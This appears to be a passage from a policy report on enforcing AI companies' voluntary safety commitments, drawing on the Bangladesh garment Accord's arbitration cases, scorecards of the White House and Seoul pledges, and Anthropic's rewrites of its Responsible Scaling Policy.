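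The claims had a mixed effect on the factories. When the unions filed the second case, none of that brand's known suppliers had finished its repairs. Over the next year, one supplier went from roughly 50% to more than 90% complete, but many others stayed near 50%. Factories were supposed to finish by May 2018, when the Accord expired. That July, two years after the first claim, the Accord still had to distribute the settlement money.

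The unions also had free lawyers, but they still had to deposit €150,000 towards the costs of the two cases, which might have deterred a smaller union. Global Labor Justice's *Model Arbitration Clauses for Disputes Arising Under Enforceable Brand Agreements* calls the process "overly expensive, time consuming and less-than-transparent", although its publisher supports such agreements.

### Did arbitration lead to more repairs?

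The Alliance reported better figures than the Accord. By January 2018, Accord factories had fixed 83% of the hazards found in their first inspections, and 500 of more than 1,800 inspected factories had completed at least 90% of their repairs. When the Alliance finished in December 2018, 93% of repairs were complete and 428 factories had completed all the important items in their original plans, according to Just Style's *Bangladesh Alliance releases final factory safety report*.

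This is evidence against the idea that companies will repair factories only if unions can take them to arbitration. But the comparison isn't a fair test of the two contracts. The Alliance's figure is 11 months more recent, and its members were fewer and mostly North American, so they may have had different suppliers or more influence over them. The Alliance also anticipated in its agreement that some factories would belong to more than one safety programme, so it could have counted repairs that factories made to meet a deadline the Accord enforced.

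The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bangladesh* (2018) reports that the Alliance also dropped 178 factories for making too little progress. If a scheme has 100 factories of equal size, of which 80 have made all their repairs and 20 have made half, its overall repair rate is 90%. Expelling ten of the slow factories and no longer counting them would raise the rate to 94% without any further repairs. The Accord expelled factories too, so it is hard to say which scheme's figures are more inflated by expulsions.

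Deaths would be a better measure than repairs, but the available claims about deaths come from supporters of the Accord. The Maquila Solidarity Network, a labour rights group that witnessed the agreement, reported that in four years no covered factory with a repair plan had a death from fire, electrical or structural hazards. This is encouraging, but the figure leaves out factories without a plan. Global Labor Justice writes that deaths from garment factory fires and collapses in Bangladesh have fallen by over 95% since the Accord began. If the starting point includes the Rana Plaza collapse, almost any later year would show a fall that large.

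### What happened after 2018

A second Accord took effect in June 2018. By then, factory owners who had lost customers were challenging the scheme in Bangladeshi courts, and the government was threatening to close it. In 2019 the Accord's committee agreed to hand its inspections to a new body, the RMG Sustainability Council, which took over in June 2020. Unions have only a third of the votes on the council's board, which also includes factory owners. The brands' promises to the unions remained in a separate agreement, and the 2021 version of that agreement still allowed the unions to take legal action.

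Three campaign groups examined the council's record in *Backsliding Toward Disaster?* (Clean Clothes Campaign, 2025). The council barred 24 factories from supplying Accord brands in 2021, but only five in the first ten months of 2024. Fewer expulsions could mean that factories had become safer, but the export records are harder to explain that way. Of the 57 factories that the council had expelled, at least 44 were still exporting more than 60 days later, and at least 13 of those were shipping to brands that had signed the Accord.

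The unions could still take brands to arbitration, but the inspectors they relied on for evidence had lost some of their independence, and arbitration is much less useful when nobody is reliably looking for breaches.

The Alliance's successor, Nirapon, fared worse. It began work in April 2019 and covered around 600 factories for 23 of the Alliance's 29 brands, according to The Business Standard's *High court imposes ban on Nirapon*. That October, after a petition from a sweater manufacturer, Bangladesh's High Court banned Nirapon's inspections and training for six months. The Supreme Court upheld the ban, according to The Daily Star's *RMG Buyers’ Alliance*. Arbitration would not have prevented the ban, because it binds only those who agree to it, and neither the factory owners nor the Bangladeshi state had signed either scheme's agreement.

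### Would brands have signed without the disaster?

The brands may have accepted arbitration only because more than a thousand people had just died making clothes for companies like theirs. The earlier history mostly supports this explanation. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitrating Bangladesh Labor Rights* (2013) describes a memorandum with binding arbitration that unions and campaigners had ready in March 2012. Gap helped shape the text but announced that October that it would run its own programme instead, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign's history of the agreement. After Rana Plaza, about 200 brands accepted a similar clause.

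However, the American retailers still refused after the same disaster, so public pressure alone did not determine what companies would sign. More importantly, the unions filed their claims three years after the collapse, when the brands had much less to fear from news coverage. An arbitration clause can outlast the pressure that produced it, because the unions' right to bring a claim doesn't depend on the public staying angry.

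Brands have also kept renewing the agreement. The International Accord announced that a record 300 had signed the current version by 2026. This suggests that brands can accept arbitration, although they may sign more readily if they expect the unions to use the clause rarely. But four brands, including Hugo Boss and LPP, indicated that they would not sign the related agreement for Pakistan when it was renewed in January 2026, according to IndustriALL's *Brands and trade unions renew Pakistan Accord*.

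### What an AI contract would need

An AI company would first need a counterparty with the right to bring a claim. The clothing unions could go to arbitration before a fire occurred because the brands had made their promises to the unions. A similar arrangement would let the counterparty challenge a skipped safety test even if no one had suffered a loss worth suing over. The counterparty could be a staff union, a group of insurers or an outside evaluator with a contract, though an evaluator that depends on the company for access might be reluctant to bring a claim.

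The duty also has to be checkable. "Install this fire door by 1 March" is easier to judge than "keep workers safe". Brackwater, the invented AI company, could promise to give a named group of biologists 30 days with every model before release, including anything it calls an update, and to let them publish their results. An arbitrator could quickly settle a dispute over whether it had kept that promise. But Brackwater could keep it and still release a dangerous model, so a contract would need to specify what happens if the biologists find something alarming.

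Finally, the two sides need to agree on a tribunal before a dispute arises. The Accord cases went almost seven months without a presiding arbitrator and took 14 months to get a ruling that the cases could proceed, which would be too slow for most disputes about AI models. A better clause would name the arbitrators, rules and seat in advance, give someone a casting vote, and let the tribunal delay a release while it considers the case. The power to delay matters because a $2.3 million settlement would be a negligible expense for a leading AI company.

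Few AI companies would want to give an outsider that power today. Gap and others turned down the 2012 memorandum too, but it gave the unions a draft to offer when brands became willing to sign. People who want AI companies to accept arbitration could write the contract now, so that it is ready if an accident makes companies willing to sign.

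## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments, scored

The clothing unions were parties to the contract with the brands, so they could take the brands to arbitration. AI companies made their main promises of 2023 and 2024 to governments, in documents that gave nobody a right to bring a claim. Academics, campaigners and journalists have judged the companies' record, mostly from what the companies chose to publish.

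### What the companies promised the White House

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, a three-page document, companies promised to:

- try to make their own models misbehave before release, and have outside experts try too (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
- protect the weights of unreleased models, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and disloyal staff;
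- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks;
- publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how the company tested them;
- research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024.

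The July promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than anything else in the industry, so a company in second place could have released new models without being required to test them. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best, which still leaves out cheaper models that are less powerful. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports that OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model" and newer OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. Neither version of the promises probably required OpenAI to publish that report.

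The companies said they intended the promises to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". They did not say which government's regulations would count, or who would decide whether the issues were substantially the same. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 now cover some of the same issues, so a company could argue that part of its promise to the White House has already lapsed.

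### After the change of administration

The Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI in 2025 but did not undo the companies' commitments. Shortly before Trump took office, FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* asked all sixteen signatories whether they would keep to them. Inflection and Scale AI said yes, and Nvidia said its position had not changed. OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements that did not answer the question. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and the article gives no reply from the other seven.

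By early March 2025 Anthropic had removed its 2023 White House commitments from its website. Its co-founder Jack Clark said the company still intended to honour them, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). In July 2026 Anthropic updated a web page that matches its safety practices to the Seoul commitments, a G7 code and several other pledges. The page doesn't match any practices to the White House commitments, but it still lists many of the practices promised in them, including red-teaming, bug bounties and published reports on new models.

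This fits what Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals told FedScoop, that companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of these areas. A company that keeps testing its models after the government that asked for the tests has left office may be doing so because it wants to, and the promise may have had little effect on its practices.

### How the sixteen companies scored

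Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did the most thorough check in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators based on their wording. A company got a point if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. News reports and leaks did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed any disagreements.

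The average score was 54% in Wang and colleagues' final version. OpenAI came top with 83% and Apple came last with 13%. Companies that signed earlier did better:

| Signed | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| July 2024 | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Apple had only five months between signing and the cut-off, but the other two groups each had over fifteen, so lack of time probably doesn't explain the gap between those two groups. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first group's business practices already suited the promises. Inflection's result supports this, because the company signed in July 2023 but scored only 37%, like several of the September signatories.

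The other six early signatories all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. They averaged 74%, against 41% for everyone else. They earned some of those points simply by being members, because the researchers counted the forum as a way of sharing information. But that affects only two of the 30 indicators, which account for about 7 of the 33 percentage points between the groups.

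Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17% and eleven companies on zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, because its grid of scores awards Palantir full marks while the text lists Palantir among the eleven. Without Palantir's points, the average is 17%.)

The two scorers initially disagreed on 24% of the scores, even though they were on the same team and had the same documents. The researchers attribute much of this disagreement to vague wording in the commitments. A company with money at stake would presumably have disputed many more of the scores.

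### One indicator: insider threats

Under the promise on model weights, each company agreed to set up a "robust insider threat detection program" to catch employees who might steal or leak a model. Wang and colleagues gave Anthropic the point because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicates that it has one. They gave Amazon no point because they found no evidence specific to Nova, its main family of models. OpenAI also received no point, although it had the highest overall score.

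Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud computing businesses, so it likely tries to detect disloyal staff. Its score of zero probably means it had not described those efforts publicly, or had not said they covered Nova.

Anthropic lost a point on the next indicator, which covers whether only employees who need access to model weights have it. Its policy described tools for managing access but did not specify that they restricted access to model weights. Another sentence in the policy could have earned the point without any change in the company's practices.

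### What a zero means

The study measures disclosure, so a company can score zero either because it did nothing or because it didn't disclose what it did. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that only the sixth promise, on public reporting, committed companies to publish anything about their models.

They counted silence against the companies anyway, because the commitments were public and high-profile and the companies had endorsed transparency. They add that relying on companies' own documents is fair in one respect, since each company controls its own score. Some secrecy about security is reasonable, because details of how a company guards its weights might help a thief. But at least one company met every indicator on weight security, so the others could probably have said more without much risk.

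This argument gives good reason to treat a zero as a failure of accountability, but only weak reason to call it a broken promise. The 17% does not mean that companies did only 17% of what they promised to protect their weights.

The scores can also be too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models got full marks on watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. This gave Anthropic four of the 30 available points. Leaving that promise out would lower Anthropic's score from 80% to 77% and Cohere's from 43% to 35%. The researchers also gave Meta a point for protecting children, based on its work with child safety groups, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

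Companies could meet vague promises with little effort. In July 2024 the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman argued in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically kept their promise to reward people for reporting flaws, even though their schemes excluded jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's safeguards. He also said that OpenAI's scheme excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues later gave OpenAI full marks on the same promise. OpenAI may have improved its scheme in the meantime, or the two assessments may have used different standards, and nobody had the authority to decide which was right.

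### The Seoul deadline

The promise that sixteen organisations made in Seoul in May 2024 was easier to check. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris, so the deadline was 10 February 2025. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral AI in France, Samsung in South Korea and Zhipu AI in China.

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found nine days after the deadline that ten of the sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave six an F. No company scored higher than Anthropic's B-, partly because the group considered every company's danger thresholds vague, including those of companies that had published on time.

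By METR's count, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a framework by December 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute had not. The Midas Project had listed Meta and xAI among the companies that fell short in February, so they had either published late or left something out.

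The six missing frameworks are a useful test of whether publicity is enough. Anybody could see that these organisations had missed the deadline, yet they still had not published ten months later. Some were not building the most advanced models and may have thought the promise hardly applied to them. Few people would stop buying Samsung phones over a missing AI safety policy. In the earlier formula for keeping a promise, the chance of recognition was close to 1, but being trusted on this subject was worth almost nothing.

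### The complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro

The campaign group PauseAI gives this account of the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro's release in a background document. On 25 March 2025 Google released an "experimental" version that anyone could use for free. It claimed the model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins" but published nothing about safety tests. On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini said there was no model card, the document in which Google describes a model and its testing, because the release was experimental.

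Google published a six-page card about three weeks after the release. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* reports that on 28 April Google added a mention of outside testers without naming them. A longer report appeared in late June.

Fortune (2025) reported in April that critics thought Google had broken its White House and Seoul commitments. The White House commitments required a report on each significant new model within their scope, and Google had praised the model in question so highly that it was hard to argue it fell outside that scope. But the commitments set no deadline, so Google could reply that its report was only slow to appear.

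The Seoul commitments left less room for that reply, because companies had promised to assess risks before deploying a model and to disclose whether governments were involved in the testing. PauseAI accused Google of violating the "spirit" of the first promise and explicitly violating the second, because Google had refused to tell journalists whether any government had tested the model.

In August, 63 British MPs, peers and members of devolved legislatures signed PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive. They demanded that Google treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and say which governments and outside groups tested each model and when.

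Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent checks by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and other outside testers, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Five months after the release, Google had answered the question it refused to answer in the spring. But it said it had shared the model with the institute only after the 25 March release.

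The complaint seems to have ended there. By June 2026, PauseAI had posted no reply from Hassabis alongside the letter, and nobody had ruled on whether an "experimental" release was a deployment. The "experimental" label resembles Brackwater's "update". The parliamentarians had the better case, because a model that anyone can use poses much the same risks whatever its maker calls it. The two sides agreed on most of the facts, so an arbitrator could probably have settled the question in a few days.

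Public pressure had some effect. Google released more information after each round of criticism, although it might have planned to publish some of it anyway. It all came too late to help anyone decide whether the model was safe to release.

### Later tallies

Others have since graded the same companies on other criteria. The most recent grades in the table come from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, as reported in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

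| Source | Evidence from | What it graded | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | To December 2024 | Public evidence of keeping the White House promises | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| The Midas Project | February 2025 | Follow-through on the Seoul promise | Anthropic, B- | Six companies, F |
| Stelling and colleagues | 2025 | Quality of twelve safety frameworks | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
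| Future of Life Institute, in Axios | July 2026 | Overall safety record | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, all failing |

These grades don't form a trend. OpenAI's 83% in the first row and its C in the institute's 2026 index measure different things, so the lower grade doesn't show that OpenAI got worse. The order of the companies is more informative. Anthropic came first in three of the four assessments and second in the other, so its position is less likely to depend on one group's choice of criteria.

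It is also hard to say whether commitments have become stronger overall. Bengio and colleagues write that commitments expanded in 2025, when twelve companies published or updated frameworks. But Axios reports that the institute's reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. A count of frameworks would not show this, because companies can publish more commitments while weakening the most demanding ones.

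### Do companies keep only the promises that pay?

Sceptics say that companies keep voluntary promises when keeping them also helps their business. When the White House announced its deal, the law firm Slaughter and May observed that the companies would already have been red-teaming their models before release and that some already published information about those models.

The sixth White House promise is a fairly good test because it covers several kinds of information, some of which help sell a model more than others. Companies specifically promised to publish this information, so silence counts as a failure in a way it doesn't for security. The counts below come from Wang and colleagues' scores for each company.

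| What companies promised to report | Companies that did, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Capabilities | 16 |
| Inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Appropriate uses | 12 |
| Limitations | 12 |
| Risks to society | 7 |
| Safety evaluations | 5 |
| Results of adversarial testing | 5 |

Every company described what its model could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Fewer than a third published safety evaluations or the results of attempts to make the model misbehave. Google followed the same pattern with Gemini 2.5 Pro, publishing benchmark claims at launch and a safety document three weeks later.

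The gap may have other causes. Companies promised to publish tests for dangerous capabilities only where doing so was responsible, and a company might reasonably withhold details of how its model handles questions about nerve agents. But that can't explain why nine companies said too little about risks to society, such as bias. Some companies also had less to report because they were not building models powerful enough to need elaborate safety tests.

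Rewards for reporting flaws fit the sceptics' view less well. A company benefits when outsiders find its bugs cheaply, and it has to publicise the reward to attract them, yet the average score on that promise was only 34% and eight companies scored zero. Perhaps they worried about the cost, or about inviting people to embarrass them. Explanations like these are easy to invent after the fact, which makes the sceptics' claim hard to disprove. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic's agreement to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models could be called either a sacrifice or good publicity.

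The scores for weight security don't test the claim. A company has strong commercial reasons to protect its model weights, which are its most valuable asset, and equally good reasons not to describe how it does so. Even a company that kept the promise perfectly would therefore probably score low.

The evidence therefore supports the weaker claim that companies are more likely to keep a promise when it serves their commercial interest, at least when the promise is to publish something. The chemical industry's programme showed a similar pattern, with fewer accidents but no reduction in pollution. An auditor with limited time would learn much more by asking for the safety evaluations that eleven of the sixteen AI companies had not published than by checking whether companies describe their models' abilities.

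## Promises to pause development, and how the companies rewrote them

If companies are more likely to keep promises that serve their commercial interests, a promise to stop developing a model should be among the hardest to keep. METR counts eight companies that have set conditions for stopping development. Of these, Anthropic is the easiest to follow over time, because it keeps the old versions of its policy online and the person who led the latest rewrite has explained it at length.

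### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which "scaling" means making models more capable. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs. Anthropic put its models of the time at level 2, meaning they might give some information about bioweapons, but not reliably enough to be useful. A level 3 model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and act on its own.

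Anthropic promised to strengthen its security before training a level 3 model, and to have experts test the model thoroughly before release. If its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them, it promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

The policy set out how a pause would begin. Anthropic would test a model for dangerous abilities at least every three months, and whenever its effective compute (roughly, the computing power behind it, adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to trigger at a sixth of the effective compute at which the model would become dangerous. The effective compute of a model just below the trigger could therefore grow fourfold before the next test and still be a third short of the dangerous level.

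If a model triggered a test before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. If the alarm was false, it would design a better test and update the policy before continuing. If the alarm was real, it would wait until it had defined the next level and built the required security. If the model had already passed the threshold, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

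Anthropic also ruled out using its competitors as an excuse. It wrote in a footnote that other companies' models posing a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body. Anthropic expected most changes to be incremental. It could imagine "a substantial loosening" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building AI that was likely to cause a global catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments.

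### Smaller changes in 2024 and 2025

Anthropic's changelog (2026) describes a review of the policy's first year. The company had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval between tests from three months to six.

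A three-day delay hardly matters, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing it. But Anthropic itself found the breach, judged it harmless and then relaxed the rule. It may well have been right that six months was a better interval because rushed tests are worse, but nobody outside the company had the authority to decide.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the month in which the company first activated its level 3 safeguards. It excluded theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard that was about to apply. The timing looks suspicious, but there is a reasonable defence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of these policies and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered such insiders, and that stopping them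 would have been unrealistic in the time available.

The 2025 text also weakened the commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included a promise to "pause training" if a model needed level 3 security that was not ready. But if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and urge the US government to act.

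This reversed the 2023 footnote at least nine months before Anthropic dropped the pause. Karnofsky writes that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. That describes the 2025 version well, but the 2023 version had a much narrower exception.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February 2026, and it took effect the same day. The table compares it with the version it replaced.

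| | Version 2.2 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training, with an exception if a rival goes ahead without safeguards | No general duty to pause; delay only in certain competitive situations |
| Weapons that novices could make with AI | Level 3 safeguards | The same or stronger |
| Safeguards for more dangerous models | Required, but largely undefined | Recommended for the whole industry, with separate company goals |
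| Reports on risk | Summaries when a model is released | A full report every three to six months, including some internal models |
| Outside review | A yearly check that Anthropic followed its procedures | The same, plus expert review of some risk reports |
| Notice of changes | Publication before a change takes effect | Publication on or before the day it takes effect |

Anthropic wrote that it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally". It now publishes its own goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and describes them as "not hard commitments". One goal is to keep central records of all its important AI development work and search them for signs of misconduct by staff or AI systems. Anthropic promises to grade its progress openly and to try not to lower goals simply because it cannot meet them.

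The new risk reports are a real gain for outsiders, but expert review is mandatory only when a report both covers a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one and, in its public version, omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. Some later changes strengthened the policy. In April, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

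Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) clarified that the company could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, but any company can do that. By 8 July, the policy had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay its most capable models in two situations. As long as it has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor at the frontier has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good.

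Neither promise covers a close race against at least one careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. They also don't cover a race in which Anthropic can't tell how careful its competitors are, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. In the model of the AI race described earlier, mutual promises worked partly because each company could see whether the other was being safe.

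The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened their pledges to pause development, some of them citing competitors' behaviour. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk of their models relative to that of competitors' models, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry.

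If a company may lower its safeguards only after a competitor has released an unprotected model, outsiders can at least check whether the release happened. But Anthropic's 2025 clause also applied when a competitor was merely "on track" to pass a threshold, so the company could have invoked it based on a forecast.

Measuring risk relative to competitors creates a different problem. Suppose three companies each offer a model equally useful to a terrorist. Withdrawing one would not make the public safer, because the terrorist could use another. Each company can truthfully report that its model adds no risk, and all three stay on sale.

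Version 3.0 partly guards against this. Anthropic must report the absolute risk of its models as well as the risk they add. If it relies heavily on the argument that competitors are just as dangerous, both the board and the trust must approve the report. These requirements make the argument harder to use quietly, but don't prevent Anthropic from going ahead.

### Why Anthropic dropped the pause

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead," according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently made similar arguments. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the public may end up less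 safe.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for the change:

- Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which was enough to rule out calling the risk low but not enough to prove it was high.
- The US government had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety, so regulation that would bind everyone looked distant.
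- One company might be unable to meet the higher security standards alone. The research organisation RAND describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible".

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. Lenient definitions would also have been much harder for outsiders to notice.

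Karnofsky also argues that the promise to pause made it harder to assess models honestly. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that within two years a model would cross thresholds requiring protection against state-backed thieves. He saw no way to build that protection in time without drastically slowing development, perhaps for years, so anyone at Anthropic who judged that a model had crossed such a threshold would trigger a disaster for the company. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

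Anthropic's log supports part of this account. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It admitted that this capability was getting harder to rule out and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like. Crossing that threshold would have required a written safety case and level 3 security rather than state-proof security, so the pressure would presumably have been greater at the next threshold.

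The problem Karnofsky describes arises generally when the company that would bear the penalty also decides whether it applies. Suppose Brackwater, the invented AI company, promises to pause for six months if its own testers find that a model has crossed a danger line. With so much at stake, the testers admit a real crossing only 20% of the time, so the average delay per crossing is 1.2 months. If the promised pause were two months and the testers admitted 80% of crossings, the average delay would be 1.6 months, so the weaker promise would produce more caution.

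But Anthropic could have relieved the pressure without removing the pause, by letting outside testers decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. The testers would have faced the same ambiguous evidence, but their employer would not have lost billions if they decided that it had. Karnofsky has a stronger objection to keeping the promise. He thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would do little good, since some competitors would treat it as an opportunity.

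### The critics and a prediction from 2024

One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic had never committed to pausing, because you have not made a commitment "if you can simply change the commitment any time". The same commenter reported that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to change course. Another commenter thought Anthropic had broken a meaningful promise on which people had based career decisions.

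Karnofsky answered that he had always presented these policies as a route to regulation, and that his earlier writing had discussed escape clauses. He was also surprised by how few critics could say who had promised what to whom. However, Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky was not at Anthropic when it made the commitments. The company's own statements are therefore better evidence of what it promised than his intentions are.

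Those statements favour the critics. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a response to the British government's support for such policies, calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its policy. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, also describes the original text as a commitment to pause.

Some people had expected the policy to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, said after the change that he had been right to call it empty, though a reader of *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* asked where he had said so in advance. Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht deserve more credit, because they argued in July 2024 that such policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". They reasoned that the investors and computing firms that pay for billion-dollar training runs leave AI companies little choice but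 to maximise profit.

They were right about the pause, but a company may keep a commitment even when it is inconvenient. Anthropic built its level 3 safeguards even though they required work across many departments and the filters sometimes blocked legitimate customers. Karnofsky believes the company would not have become so good at blocking requests for help with chemical and biological weapons without something like the policy.

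Anthropic also kept some expensive limits around the time it dropped the pause. Duffy and Eadicicco report in *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* that it rewrote the policy during a dispute with the Pentagon. The Future of Life Institute writes that Anthropic lost a contract by refusing to allow unrestricted military use of its model, out of concern about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. A company can survive losing one contract, but it could lose its place among the leading developers if it paused for several years. The race model suggests that promises are weakest when keeping them carries that risk.

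### How outsiders graded the policies

The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies for the Summer 2026 edition of its index, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The panel included the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger and the governance researcher Robert Trager. They considered 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to protection for whistleblowers. Each reviewer graded only areas within their expertise and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0.

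| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F |

Existential safety covers companies' plans for AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Reviewers called the weakened pause pledges a "moving goalpost" that had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute told Anthropic to reverse its change.

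Yet Anthropic had the best grade for its safety framework and kept its overall C+ from the previous edition. The grades average many things, so Anthropic may have gained elsewhere what it lost by dropping its promise to pause. Still, a customer or employee who looked only at the overall grade would not have known about the change.

The grades warrant caution. Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral complained that the method penalises companies that publish their model weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Two indicators reward companies for answering the institute's survey and for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and acknowledges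 that it cannot verify what companies report.

These objections matter much less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare Anthropic's 2023 and 2026 policies and see that the promise is gone, without relying on the institute.

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety frameworks in December 2025, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. This helps explain why other retreats are harder to see, since outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has raised a limit it never stated. Seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was also zero, though Anthropic scored 75%. Anthropic's overall score applies to a policy it has since replaced.

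### Pauses and calls for pauses in 2026

In the institute's account of 2026, Anthropic released its Mythos model only under strong restrictions because it judged the model, which could find and exploit unknown software flaws, too dangerous to release otherwise. In June the company released Fable 5, a successor with safeguards, to the public. Within days, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended, citing national security. The institute reports similar restrictions on an OpenAI model.

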